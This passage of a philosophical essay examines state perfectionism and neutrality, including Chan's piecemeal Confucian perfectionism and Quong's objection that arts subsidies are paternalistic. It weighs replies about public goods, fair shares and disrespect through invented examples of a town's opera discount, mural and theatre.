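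This also explains how a disputed opera grant could be legitimate. Suppose Dora finds opera tedious and votes against the grant. But she thinks her town should have a cultural budget, because she wants it to keep up the public gardens, and she accepts that residents must vote on how to divide the money. The council overrules her judgment of opera, but it does so through a practice she endorses. She is like a voter who supports having an army but opposes buying a particular tank. She can object that the town made a poor decision, but she has no obvious grounds for denying its right to make it.

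### The disputed step

A neutralist will contest Chan's claim that any test loose enough to admit education must also admit the promotion of good lives. Some questions require a collective answer. If a town has no rule about who owns a field, the strongest farmer will take it, so the town's inaction still settles who gets the field. A town without a policy on opera simply leaves residents to spend their own money as they like. Education is necessary for reasons that have little to do with opera, because children cannot pay for their own schooling and a democracy needs voters who can read.

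Chan could point out that state schools also teach music and literature, and few parents regard those lessons as an abuse of power. That makes the line harder to draw, but it does not show that adults need the same provision. The dilemma is therefore effective against a neutralist who says only that the good life is controversial, but less so against Nagel's appeal to necessity. To answer Nagel, Chan has to show that people have good reason to want a common policy on living well, and a resident who wants neither the opera nor the gardens may see no such reason.

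Quong disputes the comparison with justice in another way. He argues that reasonable citizens who disagree about justice still share some basic ideas about it, whereas their disagreements about the good life can extend to even the most basic ideas. If he is right, someone who thinks a tax law unjust can still see it as an attempt to apply ideas she accepts, but someone who finds opera worthless may share no basic ideas about the good life with its admirers.

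### Confucian goods, one at a time

Chan later applied his theory to Confucianism in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), which reconstructs ancient Confucian political ideas for modern societies. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the book proposes liberal democratic institutions shaped by the Confucian conception of the good. Confucianism includes ideals of character, family and government, so a state that adopted all of it would practise extreme perfectionism.

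Chan rejects that course because it would damage civility, by which he means an attitude of concern for the common bond between citizens who disagree. Mang (2017) explains in *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society* that Chan would instead have citizens and officials promote Confucian values one at a time, using reasons that do not require anyone to accept the whole doctrine. Chan's example is filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. An official who wants the state to promote it should explain what is good about it in terms that other citizens can assess, rather than argue that it is central to Confucianism. Chan similarly recommends a moral education that cultivates practical wisdom, courage, compassion and responsibility, which Mang suggests non-Confucians such as the American philosopher John Dewey could have supported.

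Piecemeal promotion is also meant to limit what anyone can lose. Chan contrasts it with "winner-take-all" politics, since a group that loses on one policy may win on another. Suppose a town spends 30 per resident each year on a project chosen by vote, and a resident gets a benefit worth 90 when her side wins and nothing when it loses. She comes out ahead over time if her side wins more than one year in three. Someone whose side never wins pays 30 every year and gets nothing. Piecemeal politics therefore offers the most reassurance to people who are sometimes in the majority, and little to a small minority with unusual tastes.

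The political theorist Sungmoon Kim objects that if civility matters this much, Chan should have become a neutralist. Mang answers on Chan's behalf that civility can be an important value without being an absolute limit on what citizens may do. A very heavy tobacco tax might be wrong because most smokers strongly oppose it, while a moderate one could be justified because its health benefits outweigh a smaller loss of civility. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that Chan must sometimes tell citizens that the state has good reason to override their reasonable objections, which neutralists consider disrespectful.

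Wall asks why a perfectionist with a complete doctrine could not value civility just as much, and refrain from imposing the doctrine for that reason. Mang replies that such a person might behave well, but that citizens need a shared way of justifying laws to one another, and they will not all accept her doctrine. She therefore has a reason to keep the doctrine out of public justification, but not to stop believing it.

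### Mang's objection to promoting Confucianism

Although Mang defends moderate perfectionism, he thinks it cannot support the active promotion of Confucian values that Chan wants. He holds that a political theory for a liberal society should accommodate as many reasonable outlooks as possible. The judgment that human relationships contribute to a good life fits this aim, because people of many faiths and none accept it. It is much more controversial to say that filial piety contributes to a good life. Some Confucians take filial piety to require obedience to parents in many situations, and plenty of people who love their parents reject that.

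Chan could interpret filial piety more loosely, as mutual respect and care between parents and children. Mang objects that almost anyone could then accept it, but it would no longer be recognisably Confucian. Chan answers with what he calls the "participant approach", in which citizens discuss, criticise and revise a traditional value until people from different backgrounds can see its worth. Mang finds this appealing but points out that nobody can know the outcome in advance. Citizens might decide that the state should leave filial piety alone, so the approach cannot justify promoting it now.

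Mang thinks a state that tried to be fair by promoting Confucian, Christian, Muslim and Buddhist values in turn would offend adherents of all four and show no consistent principle, as the doctrines conflict and cannot all be true. The prediction of offence is the weaker part of his case, since many justified laws offend people, and a festival may annoy citizens without wronging them. His argument about disagreement is stronger because it uses Chan's own standard. Chan allowed the state to rely on particular judgments because reasonable people widely share them, and a distinctively Confucian judgment does not become widely shared just because an official separates it from the rest of the doctrine.

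The two positions may differ little in practice. Mang considers a tax break for people who look after elderly parents, and thinks its supporters could justify it by the importance most citizens attach to such care. He denies that this would amount to promoting filial piety. A Confucian who wants the tax break could accept this broader justification and get the same policy, but she could not get official recognition that her tradition is especially worth following.

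### Why fair shares might not be enough

Chan explains which goods the state may promote and how gently, but he leaves open why people would need the help. If some residents cannot afford opera because wealth is unjustly distributed, the obvious remedy is to give them their fair share of money and let them decide whether to spend it on tickets. Once everyone has a fair share, admirers of opera can buy seats, form a society or persuade their neighbours to join them. Friendship, one of Chan's least controversial goods, usually needs no subsidy.

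On Chan's multicentred view, the state steps in where civil society falls short. He still needs to explain why civil society would fall short when people have enough money and are free to organise. Perhaps they would choose badly without encouragement, but a government that acts on this belief seems to doubt their ability to run their own lives. Quong pressed this question in 2011, and Chan addressed it in their exchange the following year.

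## Quong's charge that subsidies are paternalistic, 2011

Quong thinks that a low opinion of citizens underlies almost every explanation of why people with fair shares still need the state's help to live well. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, finds similar arguments in Dworkin and Waldron and notes that they apply whether or not the state uses force.

The opera discount in the invented town shows how the argument works. Ana would not buy a ticket at 50, but she goes when the council cuts the price to 20. Suppose the council offered her 30 in cash instead. She could still see the opera for 20 of her own money, or she could spend the cash on something she likes better. A council that cares only about Ana's good and still insists on the discount must therefore doubt that she would use the cash well by herself. Perhaps it thinks she fails to see how much opera would add to her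 life, or that she would plan to go and then stay at home watching television.

This comparison assumes that the opera house stays open whatever Ana does. Quong accepts that the state can supply a public good without doubting anyone's ability, since people would underfund such a good even if they all chose sensibly. But he thinks few perfectionist policies supply public goods.

Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, describes another exception, which he says Quong overlooks. A state might build a road to a remote and beautiful landscape so that more people can come to love it. Its officials need not think badly of people who have never been, since few sensible people would cross almost impassable country to see a view. Sládeček says the same of a road to an opera house. The exception is real, because nobody could buy a road with their share of the cash. But it covers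 only obstacles that people cannot remove by spending their own money, so it does not apply to ticket prices.

### A definition without force

Quong defines paternalism more broadly than people usually do, as they tend to think of it as interference with someone's freedom for that person's own good. Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, quotes the definition's two conditions. The agent must be trying to improve someone's welfare in a particular decision or situation that the person faces. The agent must also be motivated partly by a negative judgment about that person's ability to handle the matter well for his or her own good.

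Neither condition requires force or even the loss of an option. Billingham retells Quong's example of a man who has a conference paper to finish. His girlfriend offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes it today, because she expects that he will otherwise give in to temptation and watch football. He can still watch football, and he now has the chance of a dinner as well. He is presumably glad of the offer, so she does not manipulate him by the test that Quong took from Nozick. But she acts paternalistically, because she is trying to do him good and doubts that he would finish the paper without her offer.

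Similarly, a council that funds its opera discount from a lottery avoids the charge of manipulation, but it may still offer the discount because it has a low opinion of Ana's judgment.

The condition about ability assumes that the person already has the relevant information. If residents do not know that the town has an opera house, the council can send them the season's programme without judging their ability.

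Whether the council treats Ana paternalistically depends on its reasons, although whether it manipulated her did not. A discount is paternalistic if it is meant to improve residents' taste, but not if it is meant to fill the hotels with tourists. This makes the charge hard to apply to a vote. In his interview with Marshall, Quong says that the negative judgment need only be part of the motive. Suppose that nine councillors vote for the grant to help the hotels and three because they think residents make bad choices about how to spend their evenings. It is unclear whether the council has acted paternalistically, and Sládeček points out that most legislation has such mixed motives. Quong can avoid this problem by considering the available justifications for a policy instead of the councillors' motives. His main claim, in Billingham's summary, is that very few perfectionist policies have a justification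 that isn't paternalistic.

### Why paternalism would be wrong

Quong rejects two familiar explanations of why paternalism is wrong. One, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people are the best judges of their own good. He thinks the evidence is against this, since people are often biased or weak-willed and others can sometimes see better what would benefit them. Sládeček defends a modest version of Mill's claim. If a man finds that counting blades of grass for fifteen minutes a day calms him, he is surely the best judge of whether it does. The modest version is plausible for small, harmless habits, but it doesn't extend to choosing a pension.

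The other explanation is that autonomy matters more than welfare, so others should respect even a bad choice if it is voluntary. Quong has two objections, according to Sládeček. First, a state that valued autonomy so highly could restrict people now to protect their ability to choose later, perhaps by banning dangerous sports as well as hard drugs. Second, reasonable people disagree about how much autonomy matters, and some prefer a life of obedience in a monastery. Sládeček replies that the appeal to autonomy would permit intervention only in clear cases of self-destruction. He adds that autonomy can be a condition for a valid choice without being the highest good in life, so the appeal to autonomy would not count against a monk who freely chose to obey his abbot.

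These replies are reasonable, but they give a critic of subsidies little help. The man whose girlfriend offers him dinner is as free as before. Quong needs an explanation that still applies when nobody loses freedom.

Quong's charge rests on Rawls's second moral power, the capacity for a conception of the good. Quong holds that paternalists deny that another adult can exercise this power in the situation at hand, and so fail to treat that adult as free and equal. This is known as the moral status argument. Moles takes Quong to mean that the state should treat everyone above Rawls's minimum as if they were equally competent. Quong does not claim that everyone in fact chooses equally well.

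The argument has a comparative and a non-comparative version, which Moles illustrates with two friends who go out drinking. In the comparative version, one takes the other's phone because she thinks he will make calls he regrets, but keeps her own because she trusts herself, and so places herself above him. In the non-comparative version, she leaves both phones at home because she trusts neither herself nor him. She claims no superiority, but she still treats him as unable to control himself.

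Quong told Marshall that sufficiently compelling reasons can defeat the presumption against paternalism, and that it does not protect younger children or people with very serious mental disabilities. It is less clear whether a policy with a good enough justification is still wrong in any way. Moles reads Quong as establishing only that paternalists bear the burden of proof, which would allow a well-justified policy to be in no way wrong. But Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a distance*, quotes a passage in which Quong says that even a justified policy carries "the substantial cost of denigrating citizens' moral status". A seat-belt law can outweigh a substantial cost because it saves lives, but an arts grant that makes opera tickets cheap may not, since it provides a pleasant evening or at best a new interest.

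### Capacities and dispositions

Matthew Kramer, who had defended Raz against the charge of manipulation, argued in 2015 that subsidies imply nothing about people's abilities. Billingham reports that Kramer compared subsidizing an activity to the work of a shopkeeper, who sets her prices by estimating what her customers are disposed to buy. Nobody accuses her of treating them as incompetent. In Kramer's view, a council that cuts the price of opera is also catering to people's dispositions. The discount works because residents can weigh the ticket price against the pleasure of the evening.

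Billingham answers that what Quong calls a capacity is what Kramer calls a disposition. The man with the unfinished paper can obviously finish it, but his girlfriend doubts that he will. If she acts on that doubt for his sake, she acts paternalistically. The shopkeeper does not act paternalistically, because she sets her prices for her own benefit.

This answer keeps the discount within Quong's definition, but it weakens the link to moral status. The second moral power is a capacity in the ordinary sense, and a man who watches football when he should be writing still has it. If the council doubts only what Ana is likely to do, it has not denied that she can form and pursue a conception of the good. Quong speaks of an "effective ability" to pursue one's plans, and he could say that a strong tendency to fail amounts to lacking it. But almost everyone has such a tendency in some part of life,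 so equal standing would be very fragile if it depended on effective ability in every situation.

### Whether a true judgment can insult

Turner questions whether a low opinion of someone's judgment denies their equal moral status. It would if equal status meant having equally good judgment, but nobody believes that people are equal in this way. If equal status means that everyone deserves equal moral consideration whatever their talents, a councillor can think Ana a poor judge of how to spend her evenings and still give her interests full weight. Quong could insist that officials must act as if people chose equally well, but Turner finds it hard to believe that respect requires them to act on an obvious fiction.

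The fiction would often be large. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people's irrational choices often defeat their own goals. She concludes that governments should sometimes stop people from acting on their decisions, which goes well beyond a subsidy. Her evidence is useful to a council that thinks residents keep meaning to go to concerts and never do, but much less useful to one that wants football fans to care about opera, because a fan who never goes to the opera has not defeated any goal of his own. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Conly counts imposing values on people among the possible dangers of paternalism, though she thinks such dangers are unlikely or controllable.

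Quong's argument has some force here, because officials are sometimes right to ignore real differences in judgment. An election officer who knows that one voter has studied every manifesto and another has read none still counts their ballots equally, and doing otherwise would be insulting. But a ballot gives each voter a share of authority, which the officer would take away by giving it less weight. A discount on opera tickets leaves Ana with full authority over her evening. The analogy therefore supports Quong's argument against compulsion better than it supports his argument against subsidies.

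Turner thinks the real worry is about social status, meaning how people regard one another. Neighbours may look down on someone they come to see as needing help that others can do without. The harm depends on the policy and the society, and Turner expects it to be worse where class divisions are already deep. Free opera vouchers for residents whom the council considers uncultured would probably humiliate some of them, while a discount for everyone wouldn't single anyone out.

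In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) examine policies that treat social groups differently for their own good. They argue that when groups face different risks, a government must choose between protecting people equally and equally respecting their moral power over their own good. They also argue that such a policy can sometimes disrespect the people it leaves out.

Quong also finds it insulting that a subsidy treats everyone alike. Ben already went to the opera three times a season, yet the council offers him the same discount, as if he needed encouragement. Quong makes this complaint about Wall's example of a friend who pays you $50 to visit a natural park so that you learn to appreciate its beauty. Wall sees nothing wrong with this and concludes that the state may do the same with a subsidy. Quong replies that the friend is more likely to be justified because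 she knows you well, whereas the state treats all citizens as unable to appreciate valuable things without payment. He compares a general paternalistic policy to imprisoning every member of a racial group because one unknown member committed a crime.

Turner answers that the imprisonment violates the rights of innocent people and stigmatises them, whereas a park subsidy does neither. Legislators who approve the subsidy judge only that some people, whom they cannot name, would benefit from encouragement, and they make no judgment about Ben.

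Turner adds an example that challenges Quong's view of the friend. Suppose a stranger puts a free park ticket through your door, with a note explaining that people in general fail to appreciate nature and that she delivers tickets at random. You would probably think her eccentric. Now suppose the note says that she knows you and has noticed that you, in particular, fail to appreciate nature. The second note is far more offensive, though it is based on better information. This seems right, and it counts against Quong's claim that general policies are more disrespectful because they ignore individual differences. However, Turner holds that citizens can accept a general policy without offence only if those who govern do not actually despise them, and that governments must give citizens reason to believe this.

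### Shared failings and mistaken tastes

Moles agrees with Quong that the state should not promote controversial views of the good life, but defends nudges against the charge of disrespect. He uses "nudge" to mean a deliberate feature of how someone presents a choice. A nudge is easy to resist and would have no effect on a perfectly rational person. For example, a canteen might put fruit at eye level because people tend to reach for what is in front of them.

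A canteen manager who does this need not think herself wiser than her customers. She may know that she also reaches for the nearest food, and that she is better placed today only because she is arranging the shelf and isn't hungry. Mills (2013), in *The Problem of Paternal Motives*, similarly notes that Quong's comparative wrong occurs only when the paternalist claims some superiority. Moles also answers the non-comparative version. Rawls does not specify how efficiently citizens exercise the second moral power, so the manager can regard them as imperfectly rational without denying that they have it. The nudge also corrects only the means people use to pursue their goals.

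Moles's defence fits some arts policies well. Councillors who often mean to go to concerts but stay at home might subsidise season tickets, because they expect people who have paid in September to turn up in February. They would be trying to correct a weakness they share with everyone else. But other councillors may support the grant because they think residents underrate opera. These councillors believe they see a value that residents miss, so they do not think they share the failing. They also hope to change what residents care about, rather than only help them act on what they already care about. Moles's defence does not cover this second motive, which is the more distinctively perfectionist of the two.

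A perfectionist can still deny that the second motive is disrespectful. Reasonable people make mistakes about what is worthwhile, so the councillors could think that Ana just hasn't discovered Verdi and still regard her as their equal in intelligence and self-control. Quong would then ask why they don't simply recommend Verdi to her and let her decide whether to pay for a ticket. If they answer that she wouldn't listen, they are doubting her again. If they answer that people rarely pay 50 to try something unfamiliar, the doubt is much milder, and it is hard to see how it threatens her standing.

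### How serious the wrong is

Birks (2014), in *Moral Status and the Wrongness of Paternalism*, argues that the moral status argument is too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it cannot explain what is wrong with strong paternalism, which usually means overriding people's ends and not just their means. An official might force a man to give up stamp collecting while considering him a competent reasoner who has reached the wrong conclusion. The man would have a serious complaint, but it would not be that the official denied his ability to reason.

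Birks objects that Quong's argument is too broad because it does not distinguish worse cases of wrongful paternalism from milder ones. Sládeček recounts two of Birks's examples. In one, somebody stops a man from spending all day counting blades of grass. In the other, somebody takes away pills that help the man count but could kill him. Most people object much less to taking away the pills, although both interventions involve a low opinion of how the man runs his life. Quong can reply that saving a life outweighs the insult.

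That reply does not work where the benefits are equal. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on medical ethics, considers a doctor who operates on a patient against his will, and concludes that the insult is arguably not the main problem. Suppose the patient's wife could have got him to agree by promising him a holiday. She and the doctor have the same opinion of his judgment, and the operation does him the same good either way, but the doctor wrongs him far more seriously because he uses force. If so, the low opinion of his judgment may contribute only a small part of the wrong in familiar cases of paternalism. That is a problem for the charge against subsidies, which relies on little else.

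Volberg (2015) also objects to the focus on motives. *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* argues that Quong's definition makes impossible demands if paternalism is presumptively wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world. A woman who has watched her brother lose money for years cannot just decide to believe that he is good with it. Quong could answer that she may believe what she likes as long as she does not act on it. She could do that only by giving up much ordinary kindness, such as offering to cook her brother dinner on the day he finally opens his bank statements. A council has an easier task, because it can limit itself to policies that it could justify without doubting anyone's judgment. Volberg's objection is therefore stronger against Quong's general account of paternalism than against his use of it in politics.

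### What the argument takes for granted

Mills argues that Quong's explanation of why paternalism is wrong succeeds only when it relies on the rival explanation, which appeals to personal autonomy. In his view, much of the dispute about paternalism is about how to respect people. Those who base respect on the two moral powers will find Quong's account natural, while those who think respect requires protecting and promoting people's autonomy will judge many of the same policies differently.

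Billingham argues that Quong's objections to the autonomy account need not persuade a follower of Raz. Quong objected that the account permits paternalism that protects people's ability to choose, but a follower of Raz may not regard such paternalism as even presumptively wrong. Quong also objected that reasonable people disagree about the value of autonomy. This is a defect only if an account of respect must be acceptable to all of them, which political liberals believe and Raz denies. A follower of Raz can therefore accept Quong's definition, admit that an opera discount is paternalistic, and deny that it wrongs anyone as long as it supports people's autonomy.

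The charge is most persuasive to people who already accept much of political liberalism, so Quong cannot use it as independent evidence that political liberalism is better than Raz's view. It still has some force for others, since most people dislike condescension whatever their political philosophy. Chan, who gives autonomy no special place, cannot defend a discount simply by saying that it promotes autonomy. He would have to argue that the good the discount does outweighs any disrespect, or that it isn't disrespectful.

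On some recent accounts, paternalism is wrong because of people's rights, not because of the paternalist's opinion of them. *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)* (2024), a talk at Cambridge, defends the view that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On this view, once someone refuses a benefit, others may not cite that benefit to justify what they do to him. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, argues against related views, on which something about a person's situation rules out acting for the sake of his well-being.

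The proposal about rights avoids Turner's objection, because a person may refuse help even if the helper's low opinion of him is correct. It also gives opponents of an arts grant a narrower complaint. If Cy, who pays the tax and never goes to the opera, tells the council not to subsidise it for his sake, the council may no longer count his enrichment as a reason for the grant. It may still count Ben's, since Ben welcomes the discount.

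## Whether good lives need state support: the public goods reply

Ben welcomes the opera discount but does not need it. Quong generalized this point in reply to Chan, who had written that worthwhile lives often need the state's support. Quong asked what is left for the state to do once everyone has a fair share of rights, opportunities and money.

As Billingham recounts, Quong goes through the answers that perfectionists might give and finds that nearly all of them depend on a low opinion of citizens. On these answers, people do not know which pursuits are worthwhile, reason badly about them, or know what is best but lack the willpower to do it. In each case the state has to step in because people would otherwise waste their fair shares, which makes its help paternalistic in Quong's sense.

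Quong's exception for public goods works differently. Suppliers cannot keep anyone from enjoying a public good, and one person's use does not diminish it. ArtsJournal, an arts website, gives murals and non-commercial radio as examples. Suppose a mural costs 10,000 and would give each of a town's 1,000 residents pleasure worth 20. Each resident will see it whether or not she pays, and a single contribution of 10 hardly affects whether the town can hire the painter. Sensible residents may therefore keep their money, leaving the town without a mural. A tax of 10 each would leave everybody 10 better off. In a passage that Hume quotes, Quong accepts that people make no mistake when they hold back for lack of assurance that others will pay. The council can therefore levy the tax without doubting anyone's judgment.

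But Quong thinks this exception rarely helps perfectionists. They usually want to subsidise things like concerts, galleries, books, parks and evening classes, whose providers can charge users. If residents with fair shares of money do not buy enough opera tickets to keep an opera house open, he thinks they simply prefer other things and sees no market failure to correct.

### Kymlicka and Dworkin on culture

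In *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka agreed with perfectionists that people need a culture that offers worthwhile options, and need other people's help to judge those options. But he denied that the help has to come from the state. He argued that families, churches, clubs and critics already discuss how to live, and that people free to compare ways of life will tend to take up the better ones and abandon the worse. Mang lists Kymlicka's argument among the less popular ones for neutrality.

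A free market rewards what sells, and Kulenović, in his 2014 exchange with Quong in *Filozofija i društvo*, cites Hollywood blockbusters and Dan Brown's novels as evidence that the most profitable pursuits are not always the most valuable. This objection is partly unfair to Kymlicka, whose civil society includes donors and volunteers as well as customers. Kymlicka also allowed that worthwhile options might run short. He suggested that the state could then help pay for culture by giving tax credits to people who support cultural activities, leaving citizens to decide which activities deserved the money.

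Dworkin had gone further in 1985. He denied that a government may prefer Titian to football, but he defended public money for the arts. On Hume's account, Dworkin thought of a culture as something like a shared language, which can be richer or poorer. Artists add to the forms and ideas that everybody uses to describe and interpret life, including people who never visit a gallery. A football commentator who calls a defeat a tragedy is borrowing from the theatre. Nobody can shut him out of that language or charge him for using it, so it works like a public good even though theatres sell tickets. Dworkin wanted the state to keep this language rich without favouring particular works. He also thought that people who inherit a rich culture owe it to their successors to leave one at least as rich.

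Dworkin still has to explain why a rich culture is better than a simple one. He held that everyone has an interest in having "complexity and depth in the forms of life" open to them. But a member of a small religious community may sincerely want a simpler world with fewer temptations, and it is hard to tell her she is wrong without making a claim about what makes a life good. Hume allows that Dworkin's defence may depend on such a claim.

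The American philosopher Noël Carroll objected that many activities besides art enrich the way people interpret the world. Hume answers that several policies usually contribute to the same public good, as cleaner engines and better buses both contribute to clean air. But by Hume's own test of efficiency, Dworkin's argument would support funding schools or public broadcasters over the opera house if they could enrich the shared language for half the money.

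### What ticket sales leave out

Quong infers from the existence of tickets that opera is a private good. Hume thinks this overlooks the performance's effects on people outside the audience. A bus passenger pays a fare for a private benefit, but when enough people take the bus instead of driving, everyone in town breathes cleaner air. Billingham suggests that good museums, sporting excellence and open parks similarly benefit people who never use them, and he compares them to the French bistros that Quong discusses. How much other people benefit is a factual question, and it varies from case to case. A park that cools a whole district in summer has large effects on people outside it, while a small opera house that most residents have forgotten probably has few.

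Whether a provider can charge is also partly a matter of judgment. Patten's *Public Good Fairness* gives the example of an open-air concert in a park. Whether the concert is a public good depends on which way the stage faces and how loud the speakers are, but also on whether people find it acceptable to fence off part of the park. Quong's point that galleries and parks can sell admission therefore doesn't settle whether they should.

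In Matthew Kramer's example of a free festival, selling tickets would destroy the good that the festival is meant to produce. Billingham explains that if the festival's purpose were to give people an enjoyable day, the organisers could charge for entry, and a council that made it free to draw larger crowds would be paternalistic. But suppose the purpose is to create fellowship among the residents as citizens. Kramer thinks this fellowship would not arise if people had bought tickets, since they would meet as fellow customers. The state therefore has to fund the festival if it is to produce this good.

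Quong could reply that a rich donor might pay for it instead. Kramer has a good answer. All the residents would enjoy the friendlier town whether or not they gave money, so donors would have the same reason to hold back as the people who wanted a mural. The claim that tickets spoil fellowship is more doubtful. Plenty of village fairs charge a small entrance fee, and the neighbours seem to get on just as well. The example probably works for a price high enough to keep some people away, but less well for a token one.

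Kulenović argues that charging an entrance fee for a park would turn citizens into consumers, even if everyone could afford it. When they pay through taxes instead, he says, they declare together that the park is a common good and should be open to all. Quong replies that public funding is needed only if the state expects that people with fair shares would not keep such things available at low cost, and that this expectation is a negative judgment about their choices. He grants that a state could care only about the symbolism, but doubts that many perfectionists are so indifferent to improving people's lives. He adds that citizens of a neutral state are not mere consumers either, since they still argue about justice and the common good.

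Quong's first point is hasty. The residents who failed to pay for the mural also left it unpainted, and he agrees that they made no mistake. A council can predict that people will not buy a good and still not think they are choosing badly, provided that the good is worth more to the town than its sales would bring in. Kulenović's argument also has a gap, because it assumes a community willing to act together. Ferdman (2017), in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, objects that accounts of public goods which rely on solidarity ignore socially fragmented places. In a bitterly divided town, for example, half the residents may feel that a tax-funded park belongs to the other half.

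### How sensible choices can close a theatre

Billingham's most general reply is that a wide range of valuable options is itself a public good. The options available to each person depend on what everyone else chooses, and nobody can buy variety for themselves alone. People can therefore lose options they all wanted to keep, even if each of them chooses sensibly.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has a cinema and a theatre. The theatre costs 6,000 a month to run and sells 250 tickets at 20 each, which leaves it 1,000, or fifty tickets, short. Apart from any evenings they spend there, having the theatre in town is worth 10 a month to every resident, because their tastes may change or their children may take up acting. But the people who do not go to the theatre prefer the cinema on most evenings, and each of them would be 5 worse off if they switched. The table compares the possible outcomes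 with what happens if the theatre closes.

| What residents do | The theatre | Each person who switches | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | Closes | – | 0 |
| One person switches | Closes | −5 | 0 |
| Fifty people switch | Stays open | +5 | +10 |
| Nobody switches, but everyone pays a tax of 1 | Stays open | – | +9 |

A resident who switches alone loses 5 and the theatre closes anyway. If fifty others are already switching, she does better to stay at the cinema and still have a theatre in town. Her choice matters only if exactly forty-nine others switch, and she can't know whether they will. So the theatre closes, although its survival is worth 10,000 a month to the residents and the shortfall is only a tenth of that. Billingham adds that the loss can perpetuate itself, because once the actors have moved away and a developer has turned the building into flats, any one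 person has even less reason to try to bring the theatre back.

The council can prevent this with a tax of 1 each, without thinking that anyone chose badly. But this argument only supports keeping the theatre open, not getting more people to go. If the theatre could survive with tickets at 20, the council would need some other reason to make them cheaper. Likewise, if the opera house would stay open without Ana, her discounted visit adds nothing to the range of options, and the council seems to be trying to improve her evening.

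Voluntary schemes would solve part of the problem. The theatre could ask residents to pledge money on condition that enough others did too. This would reassure people who feared paying in vain, but it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving the pledging to others. Kymlicka's tax credits would remove that temptation, since a resident would lose nothing by giving hers away. But residents might all give their credits to their favourite pursuits. If each had a credit of 1 and only the 250 theatregoers gave theirs to the theatre, it would still be 750 short. A pursuit that many people like second best can therefore go underfunded even though nearly everyone wants it to survive.

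Kulenović has a similar case in which everyone already has enough money. Amy accepts that opera is as valuable as the Bruce Springsteen music she loves, but her time is limited, so she spends it on Springsteen and never goes to the opera. If there are too few opera fans to cover the costs, opera will die out in this egalitarian society. At a 2012 symposium in Rijeka, Quong suggested to him that opera fans could ask people like Amy for donations. Kulenović replies that opera would then depend on how good one generation of fans was at raising money, and that if they failed, later generations would never hear it live. The point about later generations is the strongest part of his reply. People who are not yet born cannot buy tickets or make donations, so a council that keeps opera going for them is not doubting any choice they have made.

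The theatre example depends on who decides that the theatre is worth 10. If residents value it that much, the council is only helping them to get what they want. But Cy may not care whether the theatre survives, in which case it is worth nothing to him and the tax costs him 1. The council could tell him that variety is good for him whether he values it or not, but that implies he misjudges his own good, which is close to the attitude that Quong objects to. Alternatively, it could say, as Raz believed, that Cy owes other people an adequate range of options.

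Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, develops the appeal to duty. Quong argues that the state does not act paternalistically when it enforces justice, because even people fully committed to acting justly cannot be sure that others will do their share. The state gives them that assurance by enforcing everyone's duties. Tahzib argues that citizens also have duties to help create the conditions for flourishing lives. If so, they need the same assurance that others are paying for the art galleries, and the state can provide it without holding a low opinion of anyone.

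This is a neat use of Quong's own reasoning, and it explains why the tax should be compulsory. But it doesn't explain why people owe one another a gallery rather than the money to build one if they want to. If Tahzib's answer is that they would spend the money on something worse, he is again doubting their choices. His better answer is that galleries, like the theatre, can close even when people want them to stay open. He also mentions externalities, coordination problems and public goods as further non-paternalistic reasons for state action.

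### Unfair shares

So far we have assumed that everyone has a fair share of money, which is not true of any real town. Kulenović thinks Quong assumes away the problem that subsidies exist to solve. He calls his view "corrective perfectionism" because its subsidies are meant to make up for an unequal distribution of wealth. He compares Quong to a critic who calls egalitarianism pointless because a perfectly equal society would not need it.

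Quong answers that the government should then give poor people the money they are owed, because offering them cheap opera tickets in its place again implies that they would spend the money badly. Hume reports that the political philosopher Harry Brighouse made a similar argument against arts programmes in poor inner cities. Brighouse objected that these programmes favour residents who happen to like the arts, and that justice requires redistributing wealth, which residents could spend as they chose.

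A perfectionist could say that redistribution on this scale will not happen soon. Mang says a fair distribution is not foreseeable, and argues that moderate perfectionist policies matter a great deal in the meantime, for the sake of good lives as well as fairness. In *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences*, Mang later made a similar objection to Tahzib's 2022 book, which ranks the promotion of flourishing below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Mang objects that if the state must fully satisfy those principles first, it may never promote flourishing at all.

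This is a good reason not to wait for perfect justice, but it only partly answers Quong. A town council cannot redistribute the nation's wealth, so doing something else need not mean that it distrusts the poor. But it could still let its poorer residents keep the 40 it takes from them for the opera, and it should explain why it does not. This is much easier to explain for things that small sums of cash cannot buy. If a poor district has no library, giving each resident 20 will not provide one, but pooling the same money might. The reason for pooling it, that residents cannot easily coordinate, would apply in a rich district too.

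### Whether the policies are still perfectionist

A policy may escape the charge of paternalism because it has a neutral justification. If the council pays for the mural because residents want one and cannot organise the payment themselves, it makes no judgment about the good life. Patten shows that neutral reasons of this kind can support even goods that only some people want. In his example, a public good costs $100 and is worth $75 to one person, $35 to a second and nothing to a third. Rawls's exchange branch could bill the first two $70 and $30, if neither understated the good's value. If the three instead vote by majority and split the cost equally, each pays about $33, so the first two gain and the third loses.

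Patten admits that the third person has a complaint. But he argues that purely voluntary schemes are also unfair, because they disadvantage people whose conceptions of the good depend on doing things with others. Someone who loves novels can buy them, but someone who loves street festivals cannot put one on alone. Patten therefore thinks that fairness sometimes justifies taxing everyone for such goods. The government only has to know that many people value festivals, and need not agree that festivals are valuable. A neutralist could accept this as a defence of arts councils, though it would equally support funding firework displays.

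A public good can also have a thoroughly perfectionist purpose. Hume imagines a theocratic state that broadcasts nothing but religious services. Anyone with a radio can listen, and one listener takes nothing from another, but the state could hardly defend the broadcasts sincerely without relying on its religion. Hume's own defence of arts funding is neutral because he relies on an interest he thinks all citizens share, in living among people who can understand one another. His example is Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, which helps white readers imagine what life was like for a black American under segregation. He argues that a society with many such works is easier to live in, even for people who do not read them. Kramer's festival could have a neutral or a perfectionist purpose. A council might want fellowship because it makes citizens more willing to support just institutions, or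 because living among friends is part of a good life.

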